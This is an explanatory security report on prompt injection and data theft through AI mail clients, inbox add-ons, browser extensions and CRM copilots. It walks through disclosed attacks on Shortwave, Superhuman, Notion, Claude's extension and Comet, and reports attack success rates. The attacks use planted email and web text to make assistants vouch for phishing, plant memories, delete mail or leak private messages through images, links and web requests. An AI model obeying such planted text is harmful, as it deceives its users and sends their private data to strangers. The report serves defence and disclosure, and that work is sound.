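Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy input combined with the power to change state. Willison objected that this pair can do harm even without the third property, [B], which he described as access to private or sensitive data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

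The reply answers the objection, but the result then depends on what people classify as sensitive. A helpdesk agent that reads complaints and issues refunds of up to £20 might have no access to private correspondence. If the company doesn't think of its refund system as sensitive, the agent appears to have two properties, but a stranger could still email it a hundred times and ask for a refund each time.

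### How data gets out

Applying either test requires knowing what counts as external communication. Sending an email is the most obvious example, since an injected instruction can tell the model to forward something to a specified address. Restricting a tool to replies does not prevent this, because a reply to the attacker's email goes to the attacker. Calendar invitations can also carry data, because each guest receives the description.

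An injected instruction can make the model write a link to a site the attacker controls, with private text added to the end of the address and a harmless label such as "Full report". When the user clicks, the browser requests that address and the attacker's server records it. If the tool posts its answer in a chat service that generates link previews, the service may request the address before anyone clicks.

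Images, which EchoLeak used, carry data in the same way but usually load without a click. The image can be a single transparent pixel, or not exist at all, because the request for it delivers the data.

A tool that can fetch web pages can make the same kind of request directly. Meta suggests restricting an agent to addresses from trusted sources and never letting it visit one it has constructed itself. Data may still leak when ordinary web pages are blocked, because a computer looks up a site's name in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, before connecting. If the name belongs to the attacker's domain, the lookup can carry data embedded in the name to the attacker's server. Rehberger showed this with Claude Code, a programming agent that normally asked for approval but allowed some lookup commands without it.

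An injected instruction can leak data through shared records without obviously sending it anywhere. A tool might copy private text into a document that an outsider can open, or into the customer-visible part of a support ticket. A monitor that watches outgoing email would not detect the leak, because the tool has only saved a record where it often saves them.

Some assistants keep notes between conversations, and an attacker can use an injected instruction to try to plant a false fact or a standing order in that memory. Saving the note sends nothing out, but the model may act on it weeks later in an unrelated conversation. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tested attacks building up across sessions. Chu classified the papers alone and excluded many industry reports, but the finding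 suggests that a good score on a standard injection test is weak evidence that an assistant's memory is safe.

### The browser's list of permitted destinations

A content security policy can close the image route. It is a list of permitted destinations that a website sends to the browser with a page. Developers can set separate lists for images, scripts, background requests and other things. If the model's answer contains an image from an address outside the image list, the browser doesn't request it, so no data leaves. This works however persuasive the injection was, because the browser applies the policy without involving the model.

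A policy fails if an attacker can receive data at one of the permitted destinations. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) explains that the email client Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, which saves data submitted through a web address. Willison also reports that in the ForcedLeak case at Salesforce, researchers registered an expired domain that was still on the list of permitted domains. Rehberger found the same weakness in a separate allowlist that ChatGPT used for images. It accepted a Microsoft cloud domain on which anyone could create storage and log the requests.

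All three lists looked reasonable if one checked only which company owned each domain. Large companies rent out space on their domains and run services that accept data from anyone, so a reviewer also needs to check who can read the data sent there.

A content security policy doesn't stop someone from following an ordinary link. It also doesn't affect requests from the vendor's own servers, where a tool may send mail or fetch pages. An application that displays answers outside a browser needs its own control over what it loads.

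### Three awkward cases

A summariser with only the `gmail.readonly` scope can still send data out if it displays images in its answers, because the window that displays them makes web requests. The product as a whole therefore has all three parts of the trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate) and all three of Meta's properties. Blocking remote images removes the automatic route, but a link can still leak data if the user clicks it. The possible loss also depends on how much mail enters the context. A summariser that receives one message at a time can leak that message and its quoted thread, while one that searches the whole mailbox can leak whatever the search returns.

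A tool that only writes drafts is harder to judge. Every Gmail scope that allows drafting also allows sending, so Gmail users have to trust the developer not to send. On Microsoft Graph, a tool without the `Mail.Send` permission can write drafts but can't send them. Creating a draft changes state, so strictly the tool has all three of Meta's properties, but Meta accepts this design if a person validates the message before it goes out.

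A reply to the attacker's email is already addressed to the attacker, and the address raises no suspicion because the user meant to write to that person. An injected instruction only has to add a confidential price or a few lines from another thread to an otherwise useful reply. If the draft is in HTML, the added text could even be invisible to the person checking it. Meta itself warns that designs that satisfy the rule can fail when a user blindly confirms.

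The third case is a tool that reads incoming mail and adds notes to a shared customer record, but can't see other records or send anything. It has two of Meta's properties if the company doesn't regard the record as sensitive, because it processes untrustworthy input and changes state. A second tool reads customer records and sends follow-up emails. It also seems to have two properties, because its developer trusts records that come from inside the company. Together, the tools let a stranger's instruction pass through the record to a system that has private data and can send mail.

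Each tool would pass an assessment on its own. Chu describes this kind of harm as emerging from a combination of authorised actions. Starting a new session, which Meta treats as a fresh context, doesn't help if the planted text is still in the record. One remedy is to keep treating text as untrusted wherever it goes. Meta suggests something similar for an internal programming agent, filtering its sources by author. A CRM that labels every automated note as written by "the assistant" would defeat this, because it doesn't record that a stranger supplied the words.

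### When attackers steal the access itself

An attacker who obtains a tool's tokens can use its permissions without prompt injection. The largest recent example involved Drift, a chat agent for company websites owned by the sales software firm Salesloft. Companies had connected Drift to other systems, especially Salesforce, where they kept customer records. In August 2025 attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to log in to those systems as Drift and export data.

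Google's threat intelligence team said the Salesforce thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, and that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attackers searched the exported data for passwords and access keys to other services. They also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft later reported that the attackers had entered its GitHub account months earlier and then reached Drift's cloud environment, where they took the tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift connections on 20 August.

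The Drift attack had real victims, unlike EchoLeak, and the published accounts attribute it to stolen credentials rather than prompt injection. Both kinds of attack exploit the permissions granted to the tool, but an injected instruction can use only the functions the developer offers the model, and a confirmation step may stop it. Someone holding the token can bypass the tool, call the provider's interface directly and use everything the scope allows, so better resistance to injection in Drift's model would have made no difference.

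Narrower scopes limit the damage from both injection and token theft. Revoking tokens ends a thief's access, but a tool reconnected after an injection is just as vulnerable to the next email. Certification is also more useful against token theft than against injection, because an assessor can examine how a vendor stores its customers' tokens and who can access them.

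## AI mail clients and inbox add-ons

An AI mail client uses its access to a mailbox more fully than most other tools do. The account holder lets it read, sort and usually send mail, and its assistant draws on the whole inbox to answer questions, summarise threads and draft replies. Some clients, such as Shortwave and Superhuman, replace the Gmail or Outlook window, while inbox add-ons put a similar assistant beside it.

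Some mail providers have their own assistants, such as Google's Gemini in Gmail. The provider runs the mailbox, the spam filter, the mail window and the assistant, so it can change any of them to fix a vulnerability. The developer of a third-party client relies on the provider for some of these parts and builds the rest. Shortwave, for example, follows Gmail's spam verdicts, so an attacker's message has to get past Google's filter first. But Shortwave decides which tool calls its assistant can make, whether answers load images, and what happens when the user clicks a link in an answer.

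More companies also handle the mail when someone uses an AI client. Shortwave lists OpenAI, Anthropic and the database company Pinecone as outside processors alongside Google Cloud, but says it runs most of its AI work on open models on hardware it controls. It sends mail through Gmail's servers, so its users' messages pass the checks that receiving servers use to confirm a sender's domain. A message that the client sent because of an injected instruction would also pass them.

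### Shortwave

In September 2025, two researchers at ERNW, a German security firm that sells assessments of AI applications, published a series of attacks on Shortwave. *Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Heinzelmann and Port, describes how they began in the chat window of their own test account, as any customer could have. They got the assistant to reveal its standing instructions, the functions it could call, and the data the software added to every request. This data included the date, the user's account, any memories stored about the user and, if a thread was open, its sender, date and subject.

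They then emailed the test account from their work addresses. The techniques they normally use to get around a model's defences failed, but a plain, polite request worked. It asked any AI assistant summarising the message to include one harmless word in the summary. Each later attack also needed only a single email.

The researchers then sent a phishing email with hidden instructions for the assistant. It was to defend the message as genuine if the user had doubts, stand by that answer if the user asked again, and display the researchers' links as if they led to Shortwave's own site. The assistant did all of this, so it would have falsely reassured a user who checked with it before clicking.

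Of everything the researchers tried, this is closest to what criminals have put in real mail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes Barracuda's October 2026 sample, in which the hidden text had much the same purpose. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports success in every run of an August 2026 laboratory test, which suggests that an unprotected summariser is easy to hijack. However, Gibney, who ran the test, works for the security vendor Forcepoint, and he tested a summariser with no safeguards rather than a product on sale.

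Heinzelmann and Port also used planted text to ask the assistant to save a memory. From then on, even in new conversations, the assistant added an advertisement for ERNW's security conference to its answers.

The researchers then targeted other mail in the account. They planted instructions for the assistant to search for a message from Google's account-notification address and append the text of the first result to a link. The summary then presented the link as a discount. If the user clicked it, the text of the private email went to the researchers' server.

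### Instructions that outlast the email

The memory attack matters more than the advertisement suggests. Shortwave added its stored notes to every request, alongside the date and the user's name. Once saved as a note, a sentence from a stranger's email was therefore presented as a fact about the user, with nothing to show who had written it, and it would remain even if the user deleted the email.

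The note also got around a limit on tool calls. Shortwave's assistant had a function for reading web pages, which the model could not call while summarising an email but could call when acting on a stored memory. So the researchers planted a memory stating that the user wanted every conversation to begin with a greeting from a particular web page, which the researchers controlled.

They could now change the assistant's instructions by editing the page, without sending another email. They first instructed the assistant to remark on the sunny weather, then to find a private email and send its text out through the web-reading function. Restricting tool calls while a model handles untrusted text is a sensible precaution, but here the untrusted text could take effect in a later conversation, when the restriction no longer applied.

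TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that Radware, another security vendor, found a way to store a malicious command in the memory of ChatGPT, which, like Shortwave, can connect to Gmail. According to Radware, OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025.

### Attacks that began with a routine command

Up to this point, the user had to ask about the attacker's email at least once. But Shortwave's chat window also offered ready-made commands such as "Organize my inbox" and "Find urgent emails". Each one fetched many messages and passed their contents to the model, so the malicious email only had to be among them.

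The researchers wrote one malicious email for each of two user commands. When the user asked for urgent mail, the assistant also looked up a security message from Instagram and sent its text out in a web request. When the user asked it to organise the inbox, the assistant created a silly to-do item and saved the memory that pointed to the researchers' web page. The user did not open the attacker's message in either case.

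These automatic leaks were possible only if the user had changed two settings. The user had to turn on web reading, which was off by default, and turn off the approval request that Shortwave showed before opening each page. Heinzelmann and Port thought users were very likely to do both, but they give no usage figures. Shortwave did not display images in its answers, which blocked the route used in EchoLeak. The same planted text could produce different results on different runs, and the researchers do not report how often each attack worked.

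With web reading turned off, an attacker could still mislead the user, plant a memory or prepare a link. Google's assistant for Workspace, in which other researchers had found a similar weakness, did not display images either. As far as Heinzelmann and Port knew, it also couldn't read outside web pages, and it showed a warning with the full address when someone clicked a link in an answer. If that is right, Shortwave was more exposed because it could read web pages and didn't show such a warning, regardless of which model was better at ignoring planted text.

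ERNW reported the attacks on 22 July 2025. Shortwave replied the next day and told the researchers on 14 August that it had added safeguards. It now shows users exactly what each memory update has saved, and it displays the full address and a warning before opening a link. The attacks had relied on hiding the saved content and the link's full address.

The other two changes are weaker. Shortwave added advice about hidden instructions to the model's system prompt, which helps only if the model follows it. It also limited web reading to paying customers, which exposes fewer people but does not protect those who pay. The researchers did not retest web reading, and when they published on 2 September, Shortwave was still considering their suggestions for that feature.

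### Superhuman

Superhuman displayed images in its answers, which made the attack much shorter. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of the AI features in other companies' products, examined the client after Grammarly acquired it. PromptArmor published its findings on 12 January 2026.

In the main demonstration, the user asked for a summary of recent mail and the assistant retrieved the messages from the last hour. One of them, still unopened, contained planted instructions in white text on a white background, though PromptArmor notes that visible text would have worked too. The pretext was that the user needed a chance to give feedback on the search results, and the planted text included the address of a Google form. The model was supposed to fill in the form with the contents of the retrieved emails and present the completed address as an image.

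Superhuman's content security policy permitted the Google domain that hosts the forms, so the user's browser requested the supposed image, and that request submitted the form. The attacker could then read the emails in the form's responses.

The user's own question had already brought the private mail into the context, so the planted text did not have to make the assistant search for anything. PromptArmor extracted the full text of several emails in one response, including financial, legal and medical material. In another test, a single response leaked parts of more than 40 emails. Like ERNW, PromptArmor gives no success rate, and it describes its own tests rather than an attack on customers.

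A second route used web browsing instead of images. Superhuman's assistant could open web pages, for example to answer questions about current events, and it accepted any URL. Text planted in an email or a web search result could make it add the contents of private emails to an attacker's URL and then open that URL, which would send the contents to the attacker.

PromptArmor found a related flaw in Superhuman Go, an assistant from the same company that reads the page open in the browser and connects to services such as Gmail, Outlook and Stripe. The user was viewing a product review site and asked whether anything in their email would help them respond to the negative reviews. One review contained planted text. The assistant found an email with quarterly financial figures and put the figures in the address of a one-pixel image, which the browser loaded directly from the attacker's site.

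In this attack, the instruction came from a web page and the mailbox was only the source of the stolen data, so even perfect filtering of incoming mail would have made no difference. Grammarly's AI documents had the same image flaw, but the assistant there appeared to process only the open document and the user's questions, so it was less likely to handle private and untrusted text together.

Superhuman received the first report on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025 and acknowledged it the same day. On Monday it switched off the vulnerable features, which protected users while engineers worked on fixes, and on Tuesday it released the first fix. Fixes for other products followed on 18 December. PromptArmor reported further findings on 5 January, and Superhuman released more fixes on 11 January.

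### How the two clients compare

| | Shortwave | Superhuman Mail | Superhuman Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the planted text | Email | Email; also web search results for the web-request route | Web page |
| How private mail got out | A link, or a web request by the assistant | An image, or a web request by the assistant | An image |
| Existing obstacles | No images; web reading off by default, with a confirmation step | An image policy that permitted Google Forms | None reported |
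| What the user had to do | Click the link; or turn on web reading and approve the request, or have switched approvals off | Ask for a summary of recent mail | Ask about an open page with Gmail connected |
| What the attacker obtained | A message chosen by searching | Whatever the summary had retrieved | An email relevant to the question |

The biggest difference was whether private mail could leak through images. On Shortwave's default settings, it could leak only if the user clicked a link. In Superhuman, asking an everyday question was enough to leak it, and the user had no chance to prevent this.

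The Shortwave attacks still matter because an attacker who can search the mailbox can choose what to steal. A message from an account-notification address may contain a sign-in alert or a recovery code, and one such message could be more useful to a thief than fragments of 40 others. A planted memory could also repeat the theft in later conversations, whereas PromptArmor reports no lasting change to Superhuman's assistant. The two teams ran different tests, so their findings cannot be used to rank the products.

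In September 2025, Heinzelmann and Port advised developers to watch for two routes in particular: images in a model's answers and web requests made by the model itself. Both routes were open in Superhuman three months later.

### Notion Mail and the wider field of email agents

Notion Mail, Notion's email client, had a narrower form of the image problem. Its drafting assistant can base an email on Notion pages the user names. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* (January 2026) explains that if an attacker planted text in one of those pages, the assistant could write a draft containing an image whose address included text from the user's request or another named page. The assistant appeared to have access only to the sources the user had mentioned, so the attacker could not search the rest of the mailbox.

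The same disclosure describes a more serious flaw in Notion's documents. The assistant asked the user to approve an edit containing an outside image, but it had already saved the edit and the browser had requested the image, so clicking "no" didn't prevent the request. TechRadar describes a similar failure in Manus, the agent that had warned Salt Labs about a hidden instruction in Gmail. In a later test, Manus ran disguised code from an email and warned the user only afterwards. Manus no longer has that flaw.

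Notion was initially slower to respond than Superhuman. PromptArmor reported the problems on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for its clients. HackerOne closed the report as not applicable before it reached Notion's staff. PromptArmor published on 7 January, and Notion fixed the document flaw that night. PromptArmor's timeline includes no fix for the mail drafts.

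The widest test so far covers openly shared email agents rather than commercial clients. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025, since updated with newer models), Wu, Nan and colleagues searched GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers publish software and models. They found 104 candidates and kept the 63 that could complete an email task on a test mailbox. Of these, 57 carried out actions without asking the user to approve each one.

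The researchers filled their own accounts with invented mail, sent planted emails to them, and counted how many it took before an agent exposed a chosen message. Every application eventually exposed the message with each of six models. The average was 1.84 emails, which would mean roughly a 54% chance per email if the odds were the same each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the most emails, an average of 2.40, and DeepSeek-V3.2 took the fewest, 1.41. Six of the applications required approval for sensitive actions, so the successful attacks on those must have involved either an approved request or an outcome that the approval step did not cover.

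Wording made a large difference. In a separate test with 480 attempts, planted text that fitted an email agent's work succeeded about 74% of the time, while four standard injection templates succeeded 5% to 8% of the time. ERNW had a similar experience with Shortwave, where its practised tricks failed but a polite request worked. Refusing a crude command to ignore its instructions is therefore a fairly easy test for a product. The low success rates of the generic injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected from the web are also weak evidence that a tool would resist a message written for that kind of tool.

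Mail clients also cannot count on spam filters to remove messages that contain prompt injections. Wu and colleagues gave 120 planted texts to four popular free classifiers, which flagged between 5% and 9% of them. Those classifiers use only the text, however, while a large provider's filter also uses information such as the sender's reputation.

The 63 applications are a selection of projects that the researchers could find and run, so the results don't show what share of commercial mail clients would fail. Many are well known among developers, though, and 41 had at least 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub. Wu and colleagues contacted 67 vendors, including the makers of four software frameworks for building such agents, and 22 acknowledged the risk. The flaws were still unfixed when the paper came out, so it does not name the affected products, and users of email agents cannot check whether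 theirs was among them.

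## Browser extensions and sidebars

A browser extension that reads mail only from the open page has no mailbox scope, so an administrator reviewing connected applications will not find it. To find out which extensions can read its mail, a company has to check its employees' browsers.

### How an extension reads the open message

An extension reads an email through a content script, which it adds to the page. The browser holds the text of a displayed message in a tree of elements called the document object model (DOM), and the content script can copy the text of any element. The extension then sends that text to a model and displays the answer in a sidebar.

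*AiFrame*, a report by Kahllon published by the browser security vendor LayerX, describes one such script. The script belonged to malicious extensions, but a legitimate extension can read Gmail in much the same way. The script started whenever the user opened Gmail, added its own buttons to the page, and kept checking for changes. It copied message text, and sometimes drafts, with a standard browser function that returns an element's text whether or not the element is visible.

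How much an extension can read depends partly on when it has access. Chrome lets a developer request access to the current tab only, which begins when the user invokes the extension, for example by clicking its icon, and ends when the user closes the tab or moves to another site. With this kind of access, a stranger's email can reach the model only if the user invokes the extension while the message is on the page. A developer can instead request standing access to named sites, or to every site, which lets the script run each time a matching page loads. The developer then decides when the extension reads the page, and can change that in a later update without a new permission request.

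Some extensions can also act on the page. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company's extension can read and type text, click links, move between pages and fill in forms, using accounts the user is already signed in to. In webmail, it can therefore do most of what the account holder can, including searching, forwarding and deleting old mail.

In the earlier example, the furniture company's extension could only display a false statement about the stranger who wanted 500 chairs. If the extension could click and type, the white paragraph could instead contain an instruction to look up another customer's prices and put them in a reply. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which a user asks Claude for draft replies and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward other emails to the attacker.

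A simpler attack worked in Anthropic's own tests for the extension's pilot in August 2025. *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* describes an email with instructions to delete the user's messages for "mailbox hygiene", which Claude did when it ran without safeguards.

### Honest, malicious and fake extensions

Reports about dangerous AI extensions cover three threats, only one of which can arrive by email. In that one, a legitimate extension passes a stranger's text to its model, and the model follows instructions in it. Superhuman Go had this weakness, although the planted text came from a web page. In the other two, the user has installed a malicious extension.

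In July 2025 LayerX disclosed an attack it named "man-in-the-prompt". LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* explains that the box where people type to an AI assistant is usually part of a web page, so an extension with a script in that page can type into the box and read the reply. In one demonstration, an extension received a question from an outside server, entered it into ChatGPT in a background tab, sent the answer out and deleted the conversation. In another, an extension typed into the Gemini panel that Google adds to Gmail. That panel can search the user's mail and contacts and any document shared with the user, and the attack worked even with the panel closed.

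LayerX says its extension needed no special permissions. But its explanation depends on the extension being able to run a script in the assistant's page, which Chrome treats as a form of access to that site, so LayerX seems to mean that the extension needed no other permissions. LayerX also sells protection against malicious extensions. An extension that can run in Gmail can already copy the open message. The main danger to someone's mail is that it can also search the whole mailbox by typing into the assistant beside that message.

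Assistants built into the browser have had similar problems. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found that an extension with basic permissions could hijack Chrome's Gemini panel and take screenshots of any website, which would include open webmail. Google released a fix in early January 2026. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described an attack that affected AI agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, and Claude in Chrome. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that some of the demonstrations could reach files and browser data.

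A fake AI extension can steal mail without manipulating a model. Kahllon traced 30 Chrome extensions, many of them posing as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, to a single operation. Fifteen contained identical code for reading Gmail, including some advertised for other purposes. When the user asked for a summary or a suggested reply, the extension sent the message text to the operator's servers. Each extension also loaded its interface from those servers, so the operator could change its behaviour without submitting an update to the Chrome Web Store. The store had labelled several of them "Featured".

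*260K Users Exposed in AI Extension Scam* (Underhill, 2026) repeats LayerX's figure of more than 260,000 users reached by this campaign. That figure appears to be a count of installations, which may be higher than the number of people. LayerX's list includes 80,000 installations of an extension that left the store in February 2025 and 50,000 of an identical copy that appeared two weeks later, and some people may have installed both. Kahllon does not report what the operator did with the mail.

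| | Honest extension obeys planted text | Malicious extension types into an assistant | Fake AI extension copies mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way to put text where the model will read it | An installed extension | An installed extension |
| Can an email carry the attack? | Yes | No | No |
| Would better resistance to planted text in emails and pages help? | Yes | Probably not, because the text arrives as the user's request | No |
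| Evidence described here | Demonstrations and vendor tests | Demonstrations | A campaign with real users |

### ShadowPrompt

Claude's browser extension once had a flaw that let any website send it a prompt as if the user had typed it. Koi Security, which sells browser extension monitoring, found the flaw and named it ShadowPrompt. The Hacker News (2026) covered the disclosure in March, after Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Koi said the extension had more than three million users.

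The extension accepted certain messages from web pages, including one meant for a new-user demonstration. The extension passed the prompt in this message straight to Claude. The developers had allowed any address ending in `.claude.ai` to send it, which was safe only if no outsider could run code at any of those addresses.

One of them hosted CAPTCHA challenges, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. The code came from another company, Arkose Labs. Koi's researcher, Oren Yomtov, noticed a version number in the address of a puzzle component, tried earlier numbers, and found an old version still online. It accepted messages from any website without checking the sender, and it displayed text from those messages as HTML. An attacker could therefore send it text containing a script, which the browser would run as if it came from a Claude address.

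The victim only had to visit the attacker's page. The page loaded the old component in an invisible frame and sent it the script, which then sent a prompt to the extension. In Koi's demonstration, the attacker obtained a persistent access token for the user's Gmail, Drive and contacts. Koi says an attacker could also have sent email as the user.

The token shows why the lack of a mailbox scope offers little reassurance. An extension that can act in a signed-in Google session may be able to give someone else lasting access, and removing the extension would not by itself cancel that access.

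Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic changed the extension to accept these messages only from the exact address of Claude's main site. Arkose Labs fixed the old component on 19 February, which protected people who still had an earlier version of the extension. Koi demonstrated the attack itself and reported no victims.

An email could have carried a link to the malicious page, but ShadowPrompt did not require the extension to read any email. Like Superhuman's image policy, the extension trusted too broad a set of web addresses.

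### The Firefox sidebar

Firefox can display a chatbot such as Claude or Copilot in its sidebar. When a user asks for a page summary, Firefox writes a prompt that includes the page's title and some of its text, then submits it to the chatbot in the user's name. In October 2025, Heinzelmann and Port found that a website could use its title to give the chatbot instructions.

The page title began with an ordinary phrase about ducks, and the browser tab was too narrow to show the rest. Later in the title, the researchers imitated Firefox's label for the end of a title, so that the text after it looked like part of the user's request. Users could see the full prompt in the chat window only if they scrolled up.

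The researchers tested the attack with Copilot connected to a mailbox. The free version could retrieve only the subject, sender and time of each message, but some websites put login codes in the subject line. The researchers planted text telling Copilot to find the latest code from Booking.com and open a web address containing it, and their server received the correct code. A tool limited to message headers can therefore still leak information that an attacker could use within minutes.

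Heinzelmann and Port think the attack worked because chatbot providers check emails and web pages for malicious instructions but treat the user's prompt as what the user wants. A user is allowed to ask for personal data and send it to another site. Firefox had put a stranger's words into the user's prompt.

The researchers reported the problem to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, on 20 October 2025 and published it on 16 June 2026. Mozilla seems to have limited the length of the title. This makes a successful injection very unlikely but still leaves outside text in the user's prompt. The researchers could not repeat the Copilot attack when they published because a separate bug had broken summaries with that chatbot.

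The flaw may also be exploitable through email. Gmail puts the subject of an open message in the page title, so a summary feature that copies titles into its prompts would copy a subject line written by a stranger. Heinzelmann and Port tested a website rather than a webmail page, so it is unknown whether a subject line would have worked.

### What the Comet audit means for extensions

Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has a built-in AI assistant that works in the user's signed-in session, as Claude's extension does. Perplexity paid the security firm Trail of Bits to audit Comet in April 2025, before the browser launched. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes five attacks from that audit. In each one, the user asked for a summary of an attacker's web page, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to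 the attacker's server.

In the simplest attack, the attacker presented the page as only part of an article. Instructions on the page directed the assistant to collect three fragments from other addresses and put their text into another web address. The first fragment's address redirected to Gmail. The assistant copied the mail it found there as if it were part of the article, then opened the final address, which sent the mail to the attacker.

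The other attacks gave the assistant different reasons to do much the same thing. A fake CAPTCHA included instructions to copy text from an "abuse detection page" and a promise to discard the data immediately. A fake security policy required the assistant to submit pages to a validator, which then reported that the content was safe. Another page contained a message written as if by the user, apologising for choosing the wrong page and authorising the assistant to share personal information with the attacker's site.

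A single test can miss a vulnerability. The researchers had put the fragment instructions in a fake system warning that accidentally contained spelling mistakes. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. The attack worked when they restored the mistakes. A tester who had tried only the corrected version might have concluded that Comet was safe from this attack.

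An attacker can also plant instructions on a page someone else owns. *Agentic Browser Security*, published by Brave, which makes a competing browser, describes hiding instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet's assistant followed the instructions to request a one-time login code from Perplexity and then open Gmail, where such a code would arrive.

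These results carry over to many extensions because an assistant that can open and read any page can carry data across the boundaries browsers normally keep between websites. A script on one site cannot ordinarily read Gmail in another tab, even though the user is signed in to both. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that each of an agent's tools, such as fetching pages or reading browsing history, moves data between areas with different levels of trust.

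An extension that can open pages in the user's session has the same ability, whatever browser it runs in. An extension that can read only the current tab lacks it, because it could not follow the redirect to Gmail. But if that tab is already Gmail, the private mail and the stranger's text may be on the same page.

Trail of Bits says the vulnerabilities are not unique to Comet. Its audit is much weaker evidence about Comet today, because Perplexity's security lead says the company closed the gaps before launch, and Comet has had more than a year of development since.

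### How often attacks on a browser extension succeed

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its extension since the pilot. The latest results with details of the exact safeguards come from its August 2026 announcement of the extension's general release. They cover two safeguards added to the model. Probes scan the pages and emails Claude reads and warn it about likely injections. A separate program, called a classifier, compares each planned action with the user's request and blocks those that do not match.

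| Published | Model and test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot, 29 scenarios | 123 test cases | None | 23.6% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, automated attacker that adapts | About 2,200 to 3,200 per result, 100 per environment | None | 8.0% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, same test | As above | Improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5, stronger attacks from professional testers | Not stated | None | 17.6% |
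| August 2026 | Opus 4.5, same test | Not stated | Probes | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Opus 5, same test | Not stated | None | 3.8% |
| August 2026 | Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, same test | Not stated | Probes and classifier | 0% |
| August 2026 | Fable 5, same test | Not stated | Probes and classifier | 0.3% |

The two sets of results for Opus 4.5 show how much the choice of attacks affects the measured failure rate. In Anthropic's November 2025 test, 1.4% of attack attempts succeeded with safeguards on. In August 2026, the same model with the strongest safeguards from that November failed 16.7% of the time. Anthropic had made other changes, including to the model's reasoning setting and the grading method, but the professional testers' attacks were stronger by design. The later rates also exclude attacks the model never encountered, for example because it didn't open the page containing them.

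Published figures for Opus 4.8 vary even more. Anthropic's safety guide for the extension lists a rate below 0.08% for the current configuration in an internal test that combines known techniques. VentureBeat reports about 31% before safeguards, from a test where professionals attacked the model in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training. A buyer who saw only one of these figures could misjudge the risk.

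The improvement since Opus 4.5 still looks real, because the August comparison used the same evaluation for both models. The zeros are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3%, the usual 95% limit of roughly 3 ÷ 129. But attackers can concentrate on whatever works instead of choosing at random.

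Attackers can also try more than once, since sending another email costs almost nothing. A separate benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan measured the effect of repeated attempts, though it does not specifically test browsers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Opus 5 a 0.2% chance of failing on one attempt and a 2.0% chance of failing at least once in 15. The figures for 15 attempts were 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

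That gap between models matters because many extensions run on models other than Anthropic's best and lack its probes and classifier. A developer may choose a smaller model to reduce the cost of summaries. Smaller models are also improving, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress for Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic has also updated its larger models since August. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed as well as Opus 5, or nearly so, or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the document, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced further models in November.

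Anthropic's August announcement gives no separate rate for instructions in email. Anthropic's probes scan what Claude reads through tool calls, but ShadowPrompt delivered the attacker's words as the user's own request. A classifier that compares Claude's actions with the user's request would then be comparing them with the attacker's instructions.

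## CRM copilots and customer-service agents

Customer relationship management (CRM) software stores a company's contacts, sales leads and correspondence. A CRM copilot is an AI assistant inside that software, and it often reads a saved copy of a customer's message long after it arrived. Customer-service agents read requests from the public, look up records and send replies. Both kinds of tool put a stranger's words in the same context as the company's customer data.

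The best-documented attacks involve Salesforce, one of the largest sellers of CRM software. They are demonstrations by security firms that sell protection for AI agents, rather than thefts from real companies.

### How outside text enters a customer record

Salesforce can sync employees' mail, and its Email-to-Case feature can turn each email to a support address into a case (a support ticket). Two other features, Web-to-Case and Web-to-Lead, can create cases and sales leads from forms on the company's website.

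The support address and the forms are the easiest routes for a stranger. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* notes that an attacker needs only the address to use Email-to-Case, and can usually find it easily. Companies often leave Web-to-Case forms on public pages that require no login. Mail sync can be harder to exploit because some products save only messages to or from people already in the CRM. A stranger would then have to become a contact first, but salespeople routinely add strangers who want to buy something.

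### What changes when the text is stored

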